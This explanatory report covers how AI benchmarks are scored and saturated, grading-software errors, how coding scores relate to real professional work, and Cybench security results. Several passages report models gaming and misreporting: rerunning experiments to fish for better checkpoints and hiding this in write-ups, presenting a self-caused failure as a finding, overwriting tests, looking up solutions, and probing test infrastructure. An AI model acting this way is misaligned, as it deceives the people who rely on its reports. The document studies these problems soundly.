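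The score is logarithmic because it should meet two requirements, and only logarithms meet both among continuous functions. It should not depend on the unit, so it uses only the ratio J/J_base, which is the same in seconds and milliseconds. Successive improvements should also add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice as much credit as doubling it once. A linear score would let a few tasks dominate. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total linear score, compared with 11% for the logarithmic score.

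The limit of 3 is a convention, but some limit is necessary. Without one, a model that doubled a program's speed would score about 693 if the expert had improved it by only 0.1%, and that task could outweigh all the others. A limit cannot make up for a weak reference. The researchers recommend excluding tasks whose reference barely improves on the baseline, and replacing references that models often exceed by enough to reach the limit.

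### Why raising the pass mark helps only briefly

A simpler remedy would be to keep pass-or-fail grading but raise the pass mark, since all the strong models pass when it is low. A high mark may separate the strong models again, but weaker ones all fail and become indistinguishable.

Dong and colleagues used ALE-Bench to test this on the same runs. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and counted the tiers among the top ten of each group.

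| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Choosing a separate pass mark for each task did not help, but six pass marks per task did, because they amount to a rough graded score. The experiment covers only one benchmark, and the researchers had to estimate many of the release dates. A real new version of the benchmark would also add different tasks, which might separate models that the old tasks could not.

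Terminal-Bench's makers have chosen to make harder versions. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, so both had plenty of room to improve, but the benchmark barely separated them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below both, at 21.1%. The makers already removed some saturated tasks for the next version, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Where graded scores do not help

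The new score did not improve every benchmark. The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten models on each benchmark. The exception is SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about making programs faster, where it covers all seven models tested. AlgoTune covers numerical programs, and MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Graded score |
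|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Giving credit for results above the reference helps mainly when all the leading models reach the reference. On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail grading still worked, and the graded score separated the models into one fewer tier because a few extreme results added noise.

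How a benchmark averages its results also matters. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, yet it put all seven models in one tier. The benchmark divides each model's speedup by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to poor results. A model that matches the expert's speedup on nine tasks but reaches only a tenth of it on one other scores 0.53.

Many coding tasks also have no quantity to grade. The researchers sampled 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found none that did. By the 3/n rule, up to about 10% of the benchmark's tasks could still have one, but most of these tasks ask for a bug fix, and their tests check only whether the program behaves correctly. A graded score would therefore add little to SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro unless someone rewrote the tasks to include a measurable quantity.

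Faster code is not always better, either. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that tailored their changes to the one program being timed. Some replaced a widely used function throughout the software, which made the timed program faster but broke other code that relied on that function. In another case, GPT-5 mini made an operation 1.98 times as fast, compared with the expert's 1.38, and would score 2.1 by the formula above. The paper nevertheless uses its patch to illustrate shortcuts that make code harder to maintain.

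A run on *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer-science research and development, must satisfy every metric, so it can fail even if its final score beats the human reference's. Human reviewers may also reject work that passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, though the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

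### Cost as a separate result

Two agents that pass the same tasks may use very different amounts of computing. Among the six agents in Terminal-Bench 2.0's top tier that recorded their token use, the median number of tokens per run varied 7.3-fold. Dong and colleagues could calculate costs from list prices for four of them, and the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of the four used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices don't reliably predict the cost of finished work.

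The harness can make an even larger difference. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared harnesses on 50 tasks and found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though their pass rates were within 8 points of each other. Most such gaps were too small to distinguish from chance.

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost next to quality instead of combining them. A combined score requires someone to decide how much extra quality justifies doubling the cost. When they varied that decision on ALE-Bench, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs changed order. A buyer with thousands of routine bugs to fix and a laboratory testing the limits of a model would reasonably weigh cost and quality differently.

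### Silent errors in grading software

Even a good scoring rule gives wrong results if the software applies it incorrectly. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards by recalculating results from their published records. These were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University, and the leaderboard for τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

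On HAL's airline test, agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. On the tasks that involve the booking database, HAL's general-purpose agent appeared 13 points worse than an agent built for the test. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often sent a closing message that did not end it. The software graded only 51% of that agent's conversations and stored the rest as failures, while it graded 98% of the other agent's. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the two agents tied.

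Most of that gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, which pass under the benchmark's rule as long as the agent leaves the database alone. On tasks that did require a change, the general agent's score rose only from 28% to 33%. Each newly passing conversation on those tasks contained the required change, so the software had recorded real successes as failures.

HAL also reported the wrong cost for many runs because its software recorded some model calls twice. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One entry listed $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it changed how the agents compared on cost.

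Updating a grader can introduce new errors. τ²-bench lets users grade old runs with new software, but the software recognised one type of run by a single agent name. It misread four files with a similar name and set up the wrong test conditions for them, which lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points, though the output still looked normal. Even a correct, announced update to τ²-bench's banking test moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

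The maintainers of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) confirmed its errors within five weeks and added warnings, but they had not corrected the published scores and costs by early November 2026. Liu checked only two leaderboards, so we don't know how common such errors are elsewhere. Such errors can also make a saturated benchmark look unsolved. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose greatly after a better harness and manual corrections to the grading, and HAL then declared the benchmark solved.

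Liu recommends that leaderboards state which version of the grader produced each score and what share of the runs it graded. HAL's entry for the general agent would then have shown 30% accuracy with 51% of conversations graded.

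## From coding scores to professional work and general capability

Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Someone deciding whether to use it for other work might infer from that score that it is good at other kinds of task, beats models with lower coding scores, will succeed about as often as it did on the test, and will produce work that needs little checking. The evidence supports some of these inferences much better than others.

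### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that does well on coding tests usually does well on other tests too. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

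Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary within one school class. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Models with near-ceiling scores mostly came out within months of each other, so their coding scores probably predict their other scores less well.

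Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor behind the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, for example 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Predicting a model's scores from this factor alone would give a typical error only about 29% smaller than always guessing the average. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores with a method based on similar cases, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

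A second, smaller factor was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks that require many steps with tools but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, which is why Epoch AI calls the factor "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that focus did not also make its 2024 and 2025 models exceptional at mathematics.

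Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for work that no developer has trained for, such as applying one company's billing rules, because a reader could infer much about performance on that work from a high coding score only in the deep world. Epoch AI takes the second factor, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, as some evidence for the contingent world.

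Other researchers disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 analyses, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can only find abilities that its benchmarks measure. Most benchmarks contain short tasks with checkable answers, so even a strong common factor might reflect skill at such tasks more than skill at work in general.

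### Rankings carry over better than levels

A score of 95% can support the claim that a model is better than one that scored 80%, or the claim that it will succeed about 95% of the time. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper for a 2026 ICML workshop, Paul argues that these claims need different evidence. Ranking models only requires the test to give consistent results, but predicting a success rate requires performance to carry over to tasks outside the benchmark. Paul predicts that rankings will hold when the tasks change but keep their structure, and that scores will drop sharply when the structure changes.

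For the first half of the prediction, Paul compared model rankings across 264,761 paraphrased questions and found that they agreed with a Kendall's τ above 0.9. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs of models keep their order. This is strong evidence that rankings survive rewording, but rewording is a much smaller change than moving from bug fixes to tax law.

The examples of collapsing scores are harder to interpret. The top score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, while the ranking stayed the same. But according to OpenAI's reviews of SWE-Bench Pro's faulty tasks, the highest score achievable fairly is slightly below 77.8%, so a flawless programmer's score could have dropped just as far.

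The other example is ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. Scores fell from 84.6% on version 2, which consists of visual puzzles, to 0.37% on version 3, which consists of small games whose rules the model must work out by playing. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on version 3. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on OpenAI's chart did not. The near-zero scores may therefore have come partly from the set-up. MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

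A video game provides a cleaner example, because only the difficulty changes. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Top human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest difficulty. Someone who saw only the 98% could not have predicted whether the model would win 17% or 85% of its runs at the hardest difficulty.

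AI systems can keep the same ranking even when the type of work changes greatly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%.

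| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 15.8% |

The model with the higher coding score would also complete nearly twice as many freelance projects as the other, though both would fail most of them. It would be hard to predict this difference from the 6.4-point gap in their coding scores.

Coding scores are a less dependable guide to overall rank among the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At that time, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

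### What maintainers thought of passing patches

Even within software engineering, code has to pass the tests and also be something the project's maintainers are willing to add and maintain. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five AI models on 95 issues. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and either accepted it or requested changes.

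The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers are therefore strict or inconsistent even with good work, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After that adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points below the test-based ones on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points without it. The models passed the tests on a little over half the issues and produced a patch that the maintainers would merge on somewhat more than a fifth, or about a third after adjustment. The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include.

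Some patches that passed the tests were rejected because they did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were rejected because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly tied on the tests, with 60, 61 and 63 passing patches, yet METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. The later Claude models improved mostly in code quality, which the test scores barely reflected.

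METR warns against treating the gap as a fixed limit on ability, since human contributors can revise a patch after comments and the agents could not. OpenAI notes that the benchmark leaves out the long exchanges between people that produced these issues and pull requests. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The study also used only one harness, and the reviewers worked without the automated checks that normally run on each patch. But METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

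METR assumed that patches that failed the tests would also have failed review. It checked this on 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on one. With so few issues, the true share of issues with wrongly rejected patches could be as high as 19%, so the check does not conflict with OpenAI's finding that many of the benchmark's tests are unfair.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release. The study therefore cannot show whether today's models have closed the gap.

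### FrontierCode: grading for code that people would keep

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that grades patches by maintainers' criteria. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, written by more than 20 maintainers of those projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainers listed blockers, the faults that would make them refuse a patch, and assigned weights to lesser criteria such as readability. A patch with a blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns the weights of the criteria it meets.

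The grader checks things that ordinary tests cannot. It runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the bug. It also limits which files the agent may change. When a correct solution differs from what the tests expect only in a function name, a language model adapts the tests to match. Many of the solutions that SWE-bench Verified rejects would have passed with this step.

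In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer considers this serious enough to block the patch. Whether the patch counts as a failure depends on whether the buyer cares about working software now or about the cost of maintaining it.

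Opus 4.8 was the best model at launch, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Each set contains the next, which implies that it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50.

| Tasks | Opus 4.8, average score |
|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | about 87% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% |

(The first two figures are approximate because Cognition picks the best reasoning effort for each set separately.) The same model can look almost fully able or almost unable to write mergeable code, depending on which third a headline reports.

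Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a coding agent called Devin and so has an interest in how buyers judge coding agents. It reports that FrontierCode's rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but outsiders cannot easily verify that figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of a later version of the benchmark, gives the verdict "Not enough info" and takes its scores from Cognition.

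### Real-SWE: private company code

A company's own software poses a different problem because no model could have read it online. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private codebases that Specific Labs licensed from businesses. In one, the agent must repair invoices that have gone out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers must never pay tax, and a rejected address must not stop the invoice. The instructions are brief, so the agent has to find the details in the code and the connected services.

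Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each task, for 640 runs. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra followed with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had roughly tied with Fable 5 for the lead on Terminal-Bench 3.0, came last with 16.2%.

Ten tasks are too few to make that order reliable. If all 80 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5.1's score would be about 11 points. If a model either always solves a given task or never does, the repeat runs add no information and the margin is about 30 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, so Fable 5.1's lead of four runs over Astra is weak evidence that it is the better model.

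Its drop from 99.1% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro is too large for chance to explain, even with a 30-point margin. The cause may be the unfamiliar code, the vaguer instructions, or the need to coordinate several services. Some of the hidden tests may also check for things that a good engineer would not infer. Specific Labs says that every requirement is either stated or reasonably discoverable, but no outside audit like OpenAI's has tested that claim. Specific Labs also builds benchmarks from private code, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are inadequate.

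### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its employees' actual work. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, from October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt, without human help.

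In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of criteria that an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the share it met. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task, and the criteria they missed tended to be the harder ones. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement.

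One of Astra's errors shows why the difference matters. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran as intended and might well have passed a test of the code alone, but the conclusion was false.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round, run in November with newer models. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% on this one organisation's work, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

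A model can average 82% without completing a single task acceptably. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting one criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real criteria are not independent, and 20 is only an illustration. But the table suggests that the share of finished work can stay near zero through years of progress and then rise quickly.

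The same pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis with 91 tasks based on long office projects full of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks biases its result against the models. Before the October round, it removed a task about making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it removes every task that a model can do, "no task met the standard" will remain true no matter how much work the models take over. The test also covers only one small research organisation, with one attempt per task.

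The two leading models rank in the opposite order on another broad test, GDPx, which the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. When GDPx was released, the best model scored only 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). For a later round, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Someone choosing a model by its coding score would therefore have missed the GDPx leader, which was also not the best model on Epoch AI's work.

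### Inventing a training method

AI research combines coding with judgement about what is worth trying, and developers' safety policies treat automating this research as a capability threshold. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

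Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each was asked to beat a strong existing method using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and at equal running time the part that counted achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5, which scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, found no real improvement.

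Both models nevertheless reported progress. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number, and Fable 5 described its repeats in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A manager who relied on the write-ups would have thought the project had succeeded. Checking them took a researcher's time, which reduces the value of delegating the work.

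Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the paper's results, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the research idea, not only having it.

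The comparison is partly unfair to the models because Epoch AI picked SDPO from published successes, and most ideas that human researchers try never lead to such a paper. A fairer human baseline would give several researchers the same starting code and budget and record how many come close. The result also concerns only one invention. Owen and Bye expect rapid progress, and say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

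### Strength above the ceiling

So far, coding scores have mostly made models look more capable than they are. But a near-ceiling score can also understate a model's ability. In 2026, AI models solved major open problems in mathematics, yet MATH-500 could barely distinguish such a model from one that is merely excellent at school competitions.

The same is now true of much harder tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it had already helped solve long-standing open problems. To judge how much better the next model is at mathematics, people will have to look at what it proves. Writing for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

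People who use the models for real work also report stronger performance than the low scores on professional tests would suggest. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and used over 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. It described Astra as a fully capable AI engineer. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

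These reports are less systematic than Epoch AI's test, but they do not contradict it. A person working with a model can correct it, choose tasks that suit it and discard its failures, whereas Epoch AI graded a single unaided attempt. A model that meets 82% of the criteria may save an expert much time even if its work is never acceptable without changes.

A near-ceiling coding score is therefore good evidence that a model can handle well-specified programming tasks with a clear check, and decent evidence that it will beat much weaker models at other work on a computer. Which of two leading models does better can depend on the type of work. The percentage does not predict a model's success rate even on a company's private code, and it gives very little indication of how much checking the results will need. To estimate that, an employer would do better to follow Epoch AI's example and grade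 the model's work on a dozen of the employer's own tasks as it would a new employee's. A dozen tasks can reveal a large shortfall but are too few to choose between two good models.

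## Cybench: what a perfect score on security exercises shows

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge it attempted, on every attempt. This is strong evidence that the model can reliably solve prepared security exercises. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform in attacks on real organisations, whose systems were not set up as exercises and may be actively defended.

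### How human solving times set the difficulty

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench* from 40 capture-the-flag tasks used in four competitions: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. They looked for a wide range of difficulty and chose tasks from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the chance that models had trained on the solutions. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works). They added a solution script to each task to confirm that it was solvable.

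One task, MOTP, involves a website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The model gets the site's address and a copy of its eight files. One file contains the username and password, both "admin", and another contains a faulty comparison that lets a visitor bypass the codes. A model that finds both weaknesses can retrieve the flag.

Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are more objective than the points organisers assign in advance, but times from different competitions are hard to compare.

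Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models in the original paper, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. GPT-4o solved 12.5%. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Because most scores were close to zero, the researchers also divided tasks into steps and gave credit for each one. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the whole tasks but 46.8% of the steps, more than any other model.

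### From 17.5% to 100%

The 2024 agent could take only 15 actions per task and kept only the last three in memory, so some of the later rise probably came from better harnesses. Anthropic's system cards show that scores rose quickly across its own models. The table gives each model's pass@1 score from its own card and from a later comparison chart in the Mythos Preview card. *Section 3*, an online summary of that card's cybersecurity chapter, lists the chart's values.

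| Model | Score in its own card | Tasks run | Later comparison, 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 82% | 39 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 93% | 37 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 37 | 96% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100% | 35 | 100% |

Accounts differ on whether Opus 4.6 reached 100% with one attempt or with 30. Anthropic's original card for the model gives 93% at pass@1 and 100% at pass@30, but the later comparison gives 100% at pass@1. Anthropic also reported 90% at pass@1 and 100% at pass@30 for Sonnet 4.6.

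Two things had changed by then. Anthropic ran two fewer tasks, and it had discovered that its grader was marking some successful submissions as wrong. Dropping two tasks can't explain the whole increase. Opus 4.6 had solved all 37 tasks at least once in 30 attempts. Even if it had solved each of the two dropped tasks only once, removing them would have raised its score to about 98%. At least some of its apparent failures were therefore grading errors. Someone who compared the 93% in one card with the 100% in the next would have seen a 7-point improvement that disappears when both models take the same tasks with the corrected grader. (The chart rounds to whole percentages, so Opus 4.6 may still have failed up to five of its 1,050 runs.)

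Anthropic says it ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of "infrastructural constraints", and it does not list the missing five, which may include some of the hardest. If Mythos Preview had failed all five, its score on the full benchmark would have been 87.5%. Anthropic gave it ten attempts per task and the other three models 30. Mythos Preview achieved its perfect score at the default effort setting, whereas its SWE-bench Verified result used maximum effort.

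### What 350 successes establish

The model succeeded in all 350 runs, ten at each of 35 tasks, but the earlier formula for a perfect score uses the number of tasks, not runs. With 35 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is 8.2%, so the model could still fail about one similar task in twelve.

Counting all 350 runs would give a limit of 0.9%, but only for the average failure rate on these same 35 tasks. Suppose one in 20 challenges of this kind requires a trick the model never manages. A random set of 35 challenges would have a 17% chance of containing none of them. An evaluator who drew such a set could run it ten thousand times without seeing a failure, and would need new challenges to find the gap.

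The repeated attempts show that the model's success didn't depend on a few lucky runs. Reliability matters in security because an attacker may get only one chance before someone notices.

The 8.2% limit also applies only to tasks of the same kind. In these exercises, someone has planted a weakness, the solver knows it exists, and the flag confirms success. Zhang and colleagues note that each challenge typically tests only one skill, whereas a real attack may have to combine several weaknesses.

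The flag is a fairly good success signal because a solver usually has to break in to get it. Other signals are easier to trigger by accident or by a shortcut. CVE-Bench, for example, asks a model to exploit a known weakness to cause a specific effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that some models had overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the weakness.

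### Targets, defenders and false leads

Cybench does not test whether a model can find a target. The MOTP prompt names the website and supplies its files, and only eight files need checking. A real attacker or security tester has far more software to search, and no assurance that any of it contains a useful weakness. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has found previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers, so the model can do some of this work. But that evidence comes from real software, and nobody could have inferred this ability from the Cybench score.

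The exercises have no defenders to notice suspicious activity, block the solver or repair the weakness partway through. A perfect score also doesn't mean that the model can break into a well-secured system. External testers tested an early version of Mythos Preview in a properly configured sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) with modern security patches, and the model found no new way to break out.

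Real targets may also contain many flaws that can't be turned into exploits. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner did not authorise. Anthropic tested how models choose which flaws to pursue, using crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Each model received crashes in 50 categories and had to develop one into an exploit. The test ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. Each model had 250 runs, five starting from each category.

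| Model | Cybench, 35 tasks | Firefox, at least partial control | Same, without the two most useful bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tie on Cybench, but their scores differ widely on the Firefox exploitation test. Almost every successful Firefox run relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. A challenge with a single planted weakness gives a model little opportunity to focus on one bug at the expense of others.

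Mythos Preview also depended on those two bugs more than the table suggests. It ran its own code, the full goal of the exercise, in 72.4% of the original runs but in only 4.4% of the runs without them. In most of the remaining successes, it only caused a controlled crash.

### Published solutions

After a competition, organisers and players often publish write-ups that explain how to solve the challenges. A model may have been trained on these write-ups, or it may look them up during the test.

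In 2024, some of the tasks were new enough to give some protection against the first problem. Nearly half came out after December 2023, when the training data of seven of the eight models ended, and those seven models had nearly all their successes on these newer tasks. Opus 4.6 no longer has that protection, because its public training data runs to May 2025, well after all the competitions.

Some evidence suggests that contamination affects scores on this kind of test. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of a university-level competition in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which were too recent to be in its training data. The 2023 challenges may also have been harder. However, CAISI found that models often tried to guess Cybench flags and never succeeded. This suggests that the models it examined, which included GPT-5 and Claude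 Opus 4, had not memorised the flags, though they could still have remembered how to solve a challenge.

The evidence of models looking up solutions is more direct. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past test records with an AI tool and found that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs had succeeded this way. GPT-5 accounted for three cases and OpenAI's older o3 for one. They found none among the other models, including the open-weight ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba. CAISI also discovered that agents had found one flag in a configuration file where someone had left it by mistake.

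*Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) had relied on public write-ups or overwritten tests. In its own study of 22 models, more than a third of successful runs involved some form of cheating when the models were not told not to cheat. That figure includes failed attempts to cheat and probing of the test infrastructure, so it does not measure how many solutions the models copied. Telling models not to cheat made cheating much less common without lowering the solve rate, which suggests that they could often solve the tasks honestly.

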